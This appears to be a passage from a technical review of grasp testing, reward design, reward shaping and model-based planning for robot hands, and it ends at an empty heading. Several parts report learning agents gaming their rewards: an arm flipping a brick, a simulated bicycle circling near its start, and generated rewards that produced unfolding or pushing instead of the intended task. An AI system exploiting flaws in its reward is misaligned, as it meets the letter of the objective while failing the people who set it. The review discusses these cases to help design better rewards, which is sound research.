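A pass-or-fail shake test gives the same result for a grasp that barely survives and one that could survive much worse. In *2D and 3D Grasp Planners for the GET Asymmetrical Gripper*, Goldberg, Ransing and colleagues (2026) followed the shake with a force-gauge test. Their gripper has a narrow jaw facing a wide V-shaped jaw that touches the object at two points. GET-2D plans a grasp from the object's outline in a single camera image, and GET-3D uses a full three-dimensional model. Both rank grasps higher if they keep force closure under small position errors, and use epsilon to break ties. The baseline grips across the middle of the object's bounding box, and the researchers also tested it with other jaws.

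The robot lifted the object, swung it back and forth at two intensities, turned the gripper by 90 degrees and repeated the swings. If the object was still in the gripper, the researchers pressed on its farthest point and recorded the peak force needed to rotate it by 20 degrees in the jaws. They recorded 0 newtons if the object fell or turned under less than 2 newtons. They tested each method 20 times, twice on each of ten objects.

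| Planner and jaws | Lifted | Survived shaking | Average force (newtons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding box, two narrow jaws | 70% | 55% | 1.20 |
| Bounding box, two wide jaws | 50% | 40% | 1.46 |
| Bounding box, GET jaws | 65% | 60% | 2.50 |
| GET-2D | 95% | 90% | 3.95 |
| GET-3D | 100% | 95% | 3.20 |

GET-3D did better on lifting and shaking, and GET-2D did better on force. Each planner had 20 attempts, and GET-3D led by only one attempt on both lifting and shaking, so the table doesn't establish which planner is better on any measure.

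The two flat-jawed grippers show a similar reversal, for which there is a plausible mechanical reason. The wide jaws kept hold of 8 objects through the shaking and the narrow jaws kept 11. Averaged over only the objects each gripper kept, the force was 3.7 newtons for the wide jaws and 2.2 for the narrow ones. A wide jaw resists twisting better, but it collides with things and can't reach into small gaps. A robot probably needs the gripper with more successful lifts to clear a table, but may need the one that resists twisting better to use a screwdriver.

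### Predicting the result by touch

If a robot could detect a bad grasp by touch before lifting, it could skip many of the tests. In *The Feeling of Success*, Calandra, Owens and colleagues (2017) tested whether touch provides this information. They fitted a two-fingered gripper with GelSight sensors, which are soft gel pads backed by a camera that films how they deform. The robot gripped an object at a random position and angle and with random force, lifted it, and waited two seconds. A classifier then used the gel images to determine whether the object was still in the gripper. After 9,269 trials on 106 objects, the researchers trained networks to predict the outcome from images taken before the lift.

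On objects outside the training data, predictions from the camera alone were 68.8 percent accurate, those from touch alone 75.6 percent, and those from both together 77.8 percent. Chance was 61.8 percent. The robot then used the predictions on 12 new objects, closing its fingers at random places near the object and lifting only when the predicted probability of success exceeded 0.9. It succeeded in 94 percent of lifts with touch and vision, compared with 80 percent with vision alone. With vision alone, it sometimes lifted when one finger wasn't touching the object. Most objects took two or three closures before a lift, but one took 45.

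Nakahara and colleagues repeated the exercise with a four-fingered hand and 200 objects. Touch raised the accuracy from 79.6 to 83.6 percent, a smaller gain than in the earlier study. On 20 new objects, 82.0 percent of lifts succeeded when the robot used touch to decide whether to lift, and 71.5 percent when it didn't. Some of that advantage comes from the robot giving up more often when it used touch. If every attempt that ended without a lift counts as a failure, the success rates are 59.2 percent with touch and 54.8 percent without.

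They also had the robot lift at random, regardless of the prediction. Of the grasps that the touch-based model would have accepted, 77 of 89 held, compared with only 18 of the 111 it would have rejected. Its predictions clearly separated good grasps from bad ones, but on the three heaviest objects, success stayed between 40 and 60 percent even with touch. The table carries an object's weight until the robot lifts it, so the fingers may sense little of that weight beforehand.

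Hogan and colleagues found the same limit. Their network predicted from touch whether a grasp would pass the shake test, with 85 percent accuracy on familiar objects and 75 percent on new ones. With heavy objects, nearly identical touch images could come from grasps with very different scores. Touch before the lift can therefore save the robot many attempts that would fail, but someone still has to run the physical test to train the predictor and to check it on objects unlike those it was trained on.

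### What one test costs and how little it tells

Calandra and colleagues' trials took about a minute each, so the whole set took more than 150 hours of robot time. The gel on their sensors tore and slipped, and they suspect that replacing it made the readings less consistent. An air freshener used in Hogan and colleagues' experiment broke before they had finished with it.

The test also moves the object, so the robot can't simply try the same grasp again. *The Grasp Reset Mechanism* (2024) describes an apparatus that drags the object back to its starting place. It ran 250 times in a row without help, and in 20 measured resets the object's orientation was off by 2 degrees on average.

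After all this, a lift test returns a single bit, and a noisy one. About half of the grasps in Rubert and colleagues' second experiment came from plans that sometimes held and sometimes didn't. To find out how good such a grasp is, the robot has to repeat it. The number of trials needed for each of two grasps, with true success rates p₁ and p₂, is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

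The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. For an 80 percent grasp and a 90 percent grasp,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196

A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 199 trials per policy. At a minute a trial, the comparison takes over six and a half hours. The number is even higher when the success rates are closer to 50 percent. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 356 trials per policy for telling a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one. Large differences take far fewer trials to detect, and about 20 per policy will usually separate a grasp that succeeds 50 percent of the time from one that succeeds 90 percent of the time.

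Robotics experiments often use far fewer trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, warns that with ten trials, a success rate near 90 percent is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way. Even 20 successes in 20 trials, as GET-3D achieved in the lift test, are compatible with a true success rate of 83 percent.

Some methods need fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a procedure that checks the evidence after each trial and stops as soon as there is enough, which took up to 70 percent fewer trials than running a fixed number. In its tests, graded scores of progress also separated policies sooner than pass-or-fail scores did, which supports using scores like Hogan's. Testing both methods from the same starting conditions can also reduce the number of trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that detecting a 20-point difference this way takes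 57 matched pairs.

*Touch-JEPA* (2026) shows why it helps to compare planners on matched scenes. Of 50 such scenes, both planners succeeded in 25 and both failed in 5. In 18 of the remaining 20, the same planner succeeded while the other failed. If the planners were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur about once in 2,500 experiments.

A simulator can easily run the test thousands of times, but the simulated test may not match the real one. Yu and colleagues replayed 100 of their real robot's attempts in simulation and got 76 successful lifts, compared with the robot's 70. The totals are close partly because errors cancelled out. The robot lifted a fabric box in 9 of 10 attempts and the simulation in only 4, because the simulated box was rigid and couldn't give way around the arm. With a heavy, smooth object, the robot succeeded 6 times and the simulation 10.

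These trial counts apply to comparing two particular grasps or two policies. A learning algorithm doesn't need 200 trials of every grasp, because a neural network pools the results of many similar grasps. The robots used by Kalashnikov and colleagues learned from one bit per attempt but needed hundreds of thousands of attempts.

### What counts as a good grasp

Every test in this section could work perfectly and still reward the wrong grasp. For example, the hand must hold the cardboard box both firmly and upright. Shaking the box would separate the grasps that Daniel and colleagues graded −1 from the rest, but a firm, tilted grip would pass as well as a firm, upright one, and the shaking might cause the tilt. Someone has to measure the box's orientation separately to tell a grade of 0 from a grade of 1.

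Some recent work measures these things separately. *DA-GRD* counts a lift as a full success only if the final grasp is also close to the one intended for the task, and lists the other lifts separately. *GraspTwin* (2026), which picks grasps to suit a spoken or written instruction, separately scores whether the robot lifted and held the object, whether it avoided hitting anything else, and whether it grasped a part that makes sense for the task.

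*Touch-JEPA* adds a limit on force. The object must stay at least 10 centimetres up during the final second, and the fingertips' combined force may never exceed 8 newtons. In one attempt, the hand held the object 8.2 centimetres up and its force peaked at 8.9 newtons, so the attempt failed both requirements. It would have passed a test that required only a 5-centimetre lift.

A force limit is especially important when the reward comes from shaking, because the easiest way to keep hold of a shaken object is to squeeze harder. Hogan and colleagues prevented this by fixing the grip at 30 newtons, and Goldberg and colleagues by using their gripper's weakest setting. Without such a limit, a hand with adjustable force that was trained only on a shake test could get a perfect score on the cardboard box by crushing it.

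## Writing a reward by hand for a whole manipulation task

A lift or shake test scores a grasp the hand has already made. To teach a robot a whole task, from reaching for an object to setting it down in the right place, engineers usually write a reward that scores every moment of the attempt. This reward is a weighted sum of terms for each stage, such as the hand's distance from the object for reaching and the object's height for lifting. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 percent said their rewards were suboptimal.

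### A reward for moving the box

Suppose the hand must pick up the cardboard box, carry it to a mark 30 centimetres away, and put it down upright and undamaged. (Daniel and colleagues hand-coded a reward from finger forces alone, but they only needed to score a grasp.) A typical reward for each time step would be

r = 0.1 × reach + 0.2 × touch + 0.3 × height + 0.2 × upright + 0.2 × carry − 0.05 × effort

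with every term scaled to run from 0 to 1. The robot also gets a bonus of 20, which ends the attempt, when the box stands within 2 centimetres of the mark and the hand has let go. Each term makes sense, and each one also rewards some behaviour that fails the task.

| Term | What it measures | A way to score well and fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Closeness of the palm to the box | Hover beside the box |
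| Touch | Share of the five fingertips in contact | Press all five fingertips on top of the box |
| Height | Height of the box, up to 10 cm | Hold the box up until time runs out |
| Upright | How little the box tilts | Leave the box standing where it is |
| Carry | Horizontal closeness of the box to the mark | Knock the box over and push it to the mark |
| Effort | Squared joint torques | Keep still |
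| Bonus | Box standing at the mark, hand off | Crush the box on the way and set it down |

The terms can also fail in combination. A hand that holds the box upright above the mark earns about 1 per step. If an attempt lasts 150 steps and the hand gets there after 50, holding the box until the end earns about 100, while the bonus for finishing the task is 20, so the best policy is never to put the box down. The designer can raise the bonus above 100, but that is enough only if the robot always places the box successfully. If it succeeds one time in ten and earns nothing more after a failure, the bonus has to exceed 1,000 before trying earns more than holding on.

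### The brick that the robot turned over

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, ran into several of these problems. They trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Their reward paid the following amounts at each of 150 steps:

- 0.125 when the gripper was around the first brick
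- 0.25 when the first brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table
- 1 when the bricks were stacked

A fuller version of the reward added smooth terms that rose from 0 to 0.125 as the gripper approached the first brick and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached the second.

With only the reward for stacking, the robot never learned the task, because random movements almost never pick up a brick and stack it. Adding the 0.25 for lifting taught it to grasp, but slowly. Adding the 0.125 for reaching sped this up, but the robot still learned only to grasp. It learned to stack from the ordinary starting position only when the reward included the smooth terms.

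Popov and colleagues describe three failures they met while designing these terms. In one, the robot learned a grasp that earned the reaching and lifting rewards but was unsuitable for stacking. In another, it kept holding the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have lost the grasp reward before the stacking reward began. In the third, it flipped the brick over, because the software computed the grasp reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify this point as the bottom face in their DeepMind post on specification gaming (2020). Flipping the brick raises that face and is much easier than picking the brick up. According to a note in the published reward, the brick can be 3 centimetres up only if the arm is holding it. This is true of the brick as a whole, but the point the software measured could be that high without the arm holding the brick.

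They also removed the need for the dense terms by starting attempts at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so the robot sometimes began with the brick almost in place. The stacking reward alone was then enough, and every training run succeeded within a million steps. This avoids the errors of a hand-written dense reward, but it requires a person or program that can already stack bricks.

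### Adding guidance without changing the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra reward is harmless. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, which have the same title, show how extra reward can cause harm. In his example, a bicycle loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching a goal on the right. If a designer adds 3 points for every move to the right, moving right and then back earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can collect points forever without reaching the goal. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle earned reward for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

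The solution is to charge for moving away exactly what the robot earned for moving closer. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is, and adds to the reward for a move from s to s′

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt, the added rewards come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is −Φ(s₀), provided the potential counts as zero when the attempt ends. This amount depends only on where the robot started, so it is the same for every policy and can't change how any two policies compare. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other kind of addition can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

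For the box, the designer can keep the bonus and the effort penalty as the real reward and use the sum of the other five terms as Φ. Raising the box then earns its 0.3 once, and lowering it loses about the same amount. With γ = 0.99, holding the box above the mark, where Φ = 1, earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per step instead of 1, so the robot no longer gains reward by waiting.

Pavlichenko and Behnke (2023), in *Dexterous Pre-grasp Manipulation for Human-like Functional Categorical Grasping*, trained a simulated hand to turn a drill around and grasp it with a finger on the trigger. One of their reward terms is the reduction in the hand's distance to its target since the last step, divided by the largest reduction possible. Moving away subtracts as much reward as moving closer adds, so the hand gains nothing by going back and forth. But this term leaves out γ. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) shows that if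 the robot still discounts later rewards, the discounted sum of plain differences Φ(s′) − Φ(s) equals a constant plus a discounted (1 − γ)Φ for each later state. The robot is then again getting a small reward for staying in promising states, which may add up to more than the reward for finishing. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the guarantee fails in attempts of limited length unless the final potential is zero. Otherwise the hand could keep the reward for lifting a box that was still in the air when time ran out.

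The potential, Φ, can be badly wrong without changing the best policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain this by showing that, for some standard learning methods, adding this reward has the same effect as starting the learner with Φ as its first guess of how much reward will follow from each state. The learner corrects this guess through experience, which takes less time if the guess is good. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming that this equivalence holds for neural networks, which most robots now use.

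Because shaping preserves the ranking of policies, it also preserves any mistake in the original reward. The bonus for the box doesn't depend on whether the cardboard is intact, so whatever Φ is, a robot that crushes the box and sets it on the mark still earns more reward than one that sets it down undamaged 3 centimetres away. The real goal in Popov and colleagues' task was stacking, so a potential would have removed the lasting gain from flipping the brick. If the whole task had been to lift the brick and the success condition had used the wrong face, no potential could have helped. Such mistakes are common even in benchmarks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of a robot-programming system's failed attempts, about a quarter of which involved a success condition that the instruction omitted or the automatic check contradicted.

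### Choosing weights one room at a time

Even with the right reward terms, a designer still has to choose how much weight to give each one. A home robot should stay away from furniture, further away from a vase, and further still from a person's head. Weights that work in one room may fail in another, and adjusting them for the second room may make them fail in the first.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write separate weights for each room and then infer a common set. Their method doesn't average the designer's weights, because some of them may be arbitrary. In a room without people, for example, any weight on distance from people produces the same motion. The method assumes only that the designer's weights make the robot move well in that room. If w is a candidate for the true weights and v is what the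 designer wrote for room M, then

P(v given w, M) ∝ exp(β × reward under w of the path that v produces in M)

where β expresses how reliable the designer is. Multiplying these probabilities over all the rooms shows which candidates fit everything the designer wrote, and the robot plans with the average of the candidates, weighted by their probability.

In studies with a grid world and a seven-jointed arm, people using this method took 51 percent less time on average than people writing one reward for all environments at once. In new environments, the gap between their plans' reward and the best possible reward was also 70 percent smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and it mostly disappeared when all the features appeared together. In the grid-world study, participants saw the correct path and chose weights to produce it,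 so the result shows that people can find weights for behaviour they already have in mind. The method doesn't help with a term that nobody thought of, such as damage to the box.

### Cloth and liquids

All these terms rely on a short description of the object. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid box, but even a coarse model of a towel, a grid of 30 by 30 points, needs 2,700. Few simple formulas over those numbers match what people mean by "neatly folded". Comparing each point with its place in a reference fold doesn't work well, because folding the left half over the right gives the same neat rectangle as folding the right half over the left, but with the points in different places. Measuring the area the towel covers doesn't work either, because a crumpled towel can cover the same area as a folded one.

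Pouring has a simpler goal, the amount of liquid in the cup, which a scale can measure. But the designer also cares about drops on the table and liquid running down the outside of the cup, and has to notice each of these problems and find a way to measure it. On a real robot, the camera also can't see a towel's inner layers. Researchers have therefore tried learned rewards for tasks such as draping cloth.

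### Rewards computed in a simulator

Simulation is a strong reply to most of these complaints when the objects are rigid. A simulator stores every position, contact and force, so the reward formula can use quantities that no real sensor could provide. The robot needs the reward only during training, so the finished policy can run on a real hand without it. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy entirely in simulation to turn a block in a five-fingered hand. They randomly varied many of the simulator's physical properties during training, and the policy then worked on the physical hand.

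Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design*, give a recent example that includes a grasp quality metric. Their four-fingered hand rotates an object about a fixed axis with the palm at various angles, using only its joint angles. The reward has these parts:

- a reward for the square of the object's speed of rotation about the right axis, and a penalty for rotation about other axes
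- a grasp-quality term
- penalties for moving the object sideways, for departing from the initial grasp, and for torque and mechanical work

Like epsilon, the grasp-quality term scores the contacts by their weakest direction, but it ignores friction limits and treats fingertips as able to pull as well as push. It therefore needs only the contact positions, which the simulator supplies. Chen and colleagues keep the term between -0.5 and 0.5 so that the hand can't make up for a lack of rotation by continuing to improve its grip.

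On the real hand, a trial counted as a success if the hand held the object for at least 10 seconds and rotated it by at least 0.15 turns. Adding the grasp-quality term raised the success rate from 24 to 56 percent with ordinary fingertips, and from 64 to 83 percent with fingertips shaped for rolling. Each figure covers 108 trials but only three training runs, so luck in training could explain part of the difference. The objects weighed only 17 to 47 grams, and the researchers wrapped two of the three in paper to increase friction.

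The metric could help here despite epsilon's poor record in predicting real grasps, because Chen and colleagues used it only to steer the hand away from fragile arrangements of the fingers. The simulation itself tested whether a grasp held, since the object fell if the grip was bad and the hand then lost all further reward for rotation. They also varied the simulated friction between 0.3 and 3.0 and the mass between 10 and 250 grams, so the policy couldn't rely on one guess about the real object.

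The method depends on a simulator that gets the important contacts roughly right, and on a great deal of simulated practice. The first of Chen and colleagues' two training stages took 1.5 billion steps, or about 2.4 years of continuous movement. Tests on the real hand clearly showed which fingertip shape was best, but tests in their simulator did not.

### Reward code written by language models

If a simulator can test a reward automatically, a program can also do the trial and error. Ma and colleagues' system, Eureka, gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator code that defines the available variables. The model writes 16 candidate reward functions, and the system trains a policy with each one and measures how well the policy does the task. The model then receives the best candidate, with a record of how the value of each of its terms changed during training,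 and writes 16 more. A run has five rounds.

In one of Eureka's examples, the loop repaired a reward for turning an object in the hand. An early version, as printed, adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand scores higher by staying away. A later version replaces this with a term that grows as the finger gets closer, and adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks. The experts' rewards came with the benchmarks and had not been through a comparable search.

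Five rounds of 16 candidates can require training up to 80 policies, and Ma and colleagues did five runs per task. *Text2Touch* (2025) applied the method to a hand with touch sensors, where fully training every candidate was impractical, so it compared them after short runs. Its simulator had more than 70 variables, and the language models often misused them until the researchers listed every name and type in the prompt.

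People still have to supply the simulator, the task description and, above all, the measure of success used to pick the winning candidate. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls the need for this measure a serious limitation, since Eureka can't define good performance itself. Its successor *RDA* (2026) adds a visual check of what the robot did, because statistics about reward terms may not show that it did the wrong thing. But the prompt for the Eureka baseline in the same paper still includes the success condition in the simulator code. The generated code also doesn't normally have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its own generated rewards therefore lack the guarantee that comes with this form, and that bonuses given at every step can encourage a robot to delay finishing, as with the box held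 above its mark.

Li and colleagues collect cases in which the generated reward favoured the wrong behaviour. One reward meant for folding a chair encouraged unfolding it, and a search for a picking reward produced pushing. They also report results from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods like Eureka. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the benchmark's score correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of whether the robot had done the task. On a benchmark for humanoid robots, the correlation was only 0.26. Nine of 67 policies for walking and crawling earned more than 75 percent of the reference reward, but the human raters judged all nine unnatural, so a search that selects policies by such a score will keep them.

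Some newer systems automate the measure of success too. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses as a baseline a version of Eureka in which a language model agent builds the simulated task and its evaluator before writing the rewards. This saves more human work, but it removes a check on the agent's understanding of the task. If the agent overlooks that a crushed box is a failure, it can leave damage out of both the reward and the evaluator, and a run that crushes the box can still count as a success.

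## Planning when the reward cannot be computed for imagined outcomes

A hand-written reward scores what a robot, or a simulated copy of it, has done. To plan, a robot must also score actions it hasn't taken, based only on the states it predicts they would lead to.

### Model predictive control

The standard planning method is model predictive control. Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, use a simple version. They first train a neural network as the dynamics model, using records of random movements. At every time step, the robot then does the following:

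1. It generates many random sequences of actions.
2. It uses the dynamics model to predict, one step after another, the states that each sequence would lead to.
3. It computes the reward of every predicted state and adds up the rewards for each sequence.
4. It executes only the first action of the sequence with the highest total.
5. It observes the state it has actually reached and starts again.

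Replanning at every step keeps the model's errors from building up, because each new plan begins from a real state. The method also separates the dynamics model, which predicts how the world works, from the reward function, which defines what the robot should do. Nagabandi and colleagues could give a simulated four-legged robot a new route by changing the reward function, without retraining the dynamics model.

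If the robot considers 1,000 sequences of 20 actions for each decision, it needs 20,000 reward values. A computer can calculate these from a formula almost at once. If each value required a 10-second physical test, one decision would take 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days, and an attempt with 50 decisions would take almost four months. Testing only the last state of each sequence would still take nearly three hours per decision.

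Even these figures understate the problem, because a robot can only test a grasp it has made. To test an imagined grasp by shaking the box, it would first have to carry out the actions that lead to that grasp, which the dynamics model is meant to avoid.

Some planners need far fewer queries. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) presents a planner that evaluates its model 15 times per time step, compared with 9,216 times for a common sampling planner. But 15 physical tests would still take two and a half minutes per time step. The planner also improves each action sequence by calculating how small changes to the actions would change the predicted reward, and a single shake test doesn't provide that information.

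### When it is safe to assume a known reward

Nagabandi and colleagues write that a planner must know the reward function or estimate it from samples, and they assume it is known. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Model-Based Actor-Critic* (2021), Wang, Wang and colleagues make the same assumption "for simplicity", although their program learns the reward in practice. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024), Bayrooti, Ek and Prorok object that assuming a known reward can be impractical in real applications, where people often can't specify the reward accurately in advance. They name three earlier methods that use the true reward function throughout training.

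The assumption is harmless when the reward depends only on quantities that the dynamics model predicts, such as the hand's position in a reaching task or the body's position when walking along a route. The reward is then as accurate as the predicted state. All of Nagabandi and colleagues' tasks were of this type.

Gripping the cardboard box is different, because a dynamics model might predict the joint angles and fingertip forces but not the points of contact or the friction. The grade may also depend on a push that the plan doesn't include.

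The robot could include the test in its plan by imagining that it grasps, lifts and shakes the box, then checking whether the box is still in its hand in the predicted outcome. This check is easy to write as a formula, but it is useful only if the dynamics model can predict when the box will slip. Predicting that is no easier than writing the original reward. For example, the physics simulation that Rubert and colleagues tested was often wrong about whether real grasps would hold.

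### Predicting the reward along with the state

Many current systems learn to predict the reward too. A learned model that a robot uses to imagine the future is often called a world model. Spieler and Behnke build mainly on one called TD-MPC2, which has five parts:

- an encoder, which compresses the robot's observation into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state
- a dynamics network, which predicts the next latent state
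- a reward network, which predicts the reward for an action in a latent state
- a value network, which estimates the reward still to come after the last planned step
- a policy, which proposes actions

The parts learn together, and the latent state doesn't need enough detail to reconstruct the observation. It can mostly hold information that helps predict rewards and later states. If the fingertip forces contain some sign that a box will survive shaking, training on shake-test results can teach the encoder to keep that information.

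Each reward query now takes only one pass through a network. The physical tests are still necessary, but they happen during training. Spieler and Behnke's 24 main tasks came from simulated benchmarks, which supply the training rewards without physical tests. Their planner could outperform the sampling planner on these tasks with far fewer evaluations.

A planner searches for the sequence with the highest predicted reward, so it can choose one whose reward was overestimated. Suppose only one of 1,000 candidate sequences would succeed, and the reward network wrongly classifies 1 percent of the failures as successes. About ten failures then look as good as the one success, so the robot has about a 1 in 11 chance of choosing correctly, even though the network is 99 percent accurate.

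Spieler and Behnke reduce this risk by subtracting a penalty when the estimates of several value networks differ. The penalty is 0.01 times the average estimate times the standard deviation, so an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 lower the score by 0.2. Wang and colleagues discard the highest estimates and average the rest, because they found that a small fraction of their estimates were far too high while the others were reasonable. If four estimates are 10, 11, 12 and 40, discarding the highest lowers the average from about 18 to 11. Both methods rely on differences between the estimates, but all the networks may overestimate the value of a bad grip if they were trained on the same tests and none of those tests included it.

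Penalizing uncertainty also discourages the robot from trying unfamiliar grips, some of which may be better than the ones it knows. Bayrooti and colleagues instead use a model that predicts a range of plausible next states and rewards, and during training the robot practises in imagination on the more rewarding possibilities. The model predicts each state and its reward together, because otherwise it could pair a high reward with a state in which the box is still on the table. In simulation, the method learned at least as fast as earlier ones on standard tasks, and much faster on some tasks with sparse rewards or penalties for acting.

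The robot can correct this optimism only if it sees the reward after a real attempt. If it tries a promising grip and nobody shakes the box, it still doesn't know whether the grip was firm.

### Paying to see a reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which first appeared at a 2016 workshop, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) include the cost of observing rewards in the problem. At each step, the robot chooses an action and whether to pay a query cost c to see the reward. It tries to maximize its total reward minus its total query costs. Rewards it doesn't see still count, just as a poorly gripped box can fall whether or not anyone has tested the grip.

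Suppose a robot has to move 1,000 boxes. Grip A is known to hold 80 percent of the time. Grip B is new and equally likely to hold 90 percent or 50 percent of the time. The robot should use A, since B's expected rate is only 70 percent. If it knew B's true rate, it would use B if that rate were 90 percent and A if it were 50 percent, for an expected rate of 85 percent. Knowing B's rate would therefore let the robot move 50 more boxes on average.

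The robot can learn about B only by testing it on a practice box, and each test gives one success or failure.

| Tests of grip B | Robot switches to B after | Expected extra boxes out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | 0 |
| 2 | 2 successes | 3 |
| 10 | at least 8 successes | 38 |
| Perfect knowledge | B's true rate is 90 percent | 50 |

One test is worth nothing, because even a success raises B's expected rate only to 76 percent, and the robot would still choose A. But ten tests are worth 38 boxes, so the robot should run them if each costs less than the value of 3.8 boxes. Krueger and colleagues warn that a robot which considers only the value of the next query will therefore often stop too early. Tests also become less useful as the remaining work shrinks. With only 20 boxes to move, the same ten tests would be worth less than one box. For choices like this one, the best strategy is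 therefore to run tests for a while and then stop for good.

In tasks with several steps, knowing some rewards doesn't help the robot choose a plan. If every plan begins with the hand above the table, the reward for that state can't affect which plan is best. Schulze and Evans (2018) illustrate this with two simple mazes in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. In one, the path forks only at the end, so the robot should query only the reward at the fork. In the other, the path forks at the start, so every later reward affects which branch is better.

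They also show that standard ways of exploring fail here. An optimistic robot assumes that uncertain rewards are high and plans as if this were true. If it already knew the rewards, it would have no reason to pay to see them, so it never pays and never learns. Schulze and Evans instead have the robot simulate how it would use the information it buys. This came close to the best possible performance on small problems, but larger ones were difficult, and a hand with 15 joints has vastly more possible states than their mazes. (Choosing which rollouts a person should rate involves a similar trade-off.)

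A fixed penalty for seeing the reward is also a simplification, because the robot may have to do something before anyone can see it. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), rewards are visible only after the robot presses a button, and it loses reward while the monitoring is on. The best policy is to go straight to the goal without pressing the button, but the robot has to press it during training to find out where the goal is. A robot that has to carry each box to a shaking machine to get a grade faces a similar problem. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) distinguishes this problem from a hidden state, since a robot could know the whole state and still not see the reward. In the cardboard box task, the state and the reward are both partly hidden.

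Some rewards may never be visible. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the robot assume the worst about these. For example, if no camera can see whether a grip from behind the box is good, the robot will eventually treat every such grip as a failure, even if one of them is the best available. This is the best policy for the worst case consistent with what the robot can observe. But the same pessimism could make the robot avoid grips whose rewards are merely hard to see, so the algorithm also uses some attempts to try to observe every reward it hasn't yet seen. The researchers proved a limit on how much experience the algorithm needs, and it learned faster than an earlier algorithm on more than 48 benchmarks, all with a finite list of states and actions.

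### States that never occur

Rewards can be measured only in states that the robot can reach. An imperfect dynamics model also predicts states that can't occur, such as a fingertip 3 millimetres inside the cardboard. No test can measure the reward for such a state, but the planner still has to score it.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates the problem with a simple video game. A spaceship fires bullets at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot, and earns 20 for hitting the centre of a target or 10 for hitting it anywhere else. The shape of the explosion shows how many points the hit earned. The dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it in the previous image. For some pixels of the explosion, the patch is too small to include the bullet, so the model predicts a deformed explosion that never appears in the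 game.

The obvious reward function checks for the correct explosions. It scores every real game image correctly but gives no points for the deformed image, so a planner that uses it assigns no value to hitting the target. Talvitie found that planning failed with this "perfect" reward function and worked poorly with a reward model trained on real images.

The remedy is to train the reward model on the dynamics model's mistakes. Talvitie runs the same actions in the game and in the dynamics model, and pairs each predicted image with the reward the game gave at that step. If the game gave 20 points when the dynamics model predicted a deformed explosion, the reward model learns that the deformed explosion is worth 20 points. With this reward model, planning worked about as well as with a perfect dynamics model.

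Talvitie also proves why this can work. Let sₜ be the real state after t steps, zₜ the predicted state after the same actions, R the true reward and R̂ the learned one. The average error in the predicted return of a rollout is at most

E|R(s₁, a₁) − R̂(z₁, a₁)| + γ E|R(s₂, a₂) − R̂(z₂, a₂)| + γ² E|R(s₃, a₃) − R̂(z₃, a₃)| + …

The formula doesn't require zₜ to resemble sₜ. The dynamics model may wrongly predict that a hand will pass through the cardboard, but this error need not harm the plan if the reward model has learned what usually happens in reality when the dynamics model makes that prediction.

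The proof assumes that the same actions always have the same result, but the same planned grasp can hold once and fail the next time. It also assumes that the actions in a rollout don't depend on the states along the way, which is false for a hand that tightens its grip when it senses the box slipping. The remedy also requires real attempts to compare with the predictions, and the robot probably has to collect new pairs whenever the dynamics model changes enough to make different mistakes.

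### Scoring imagined video

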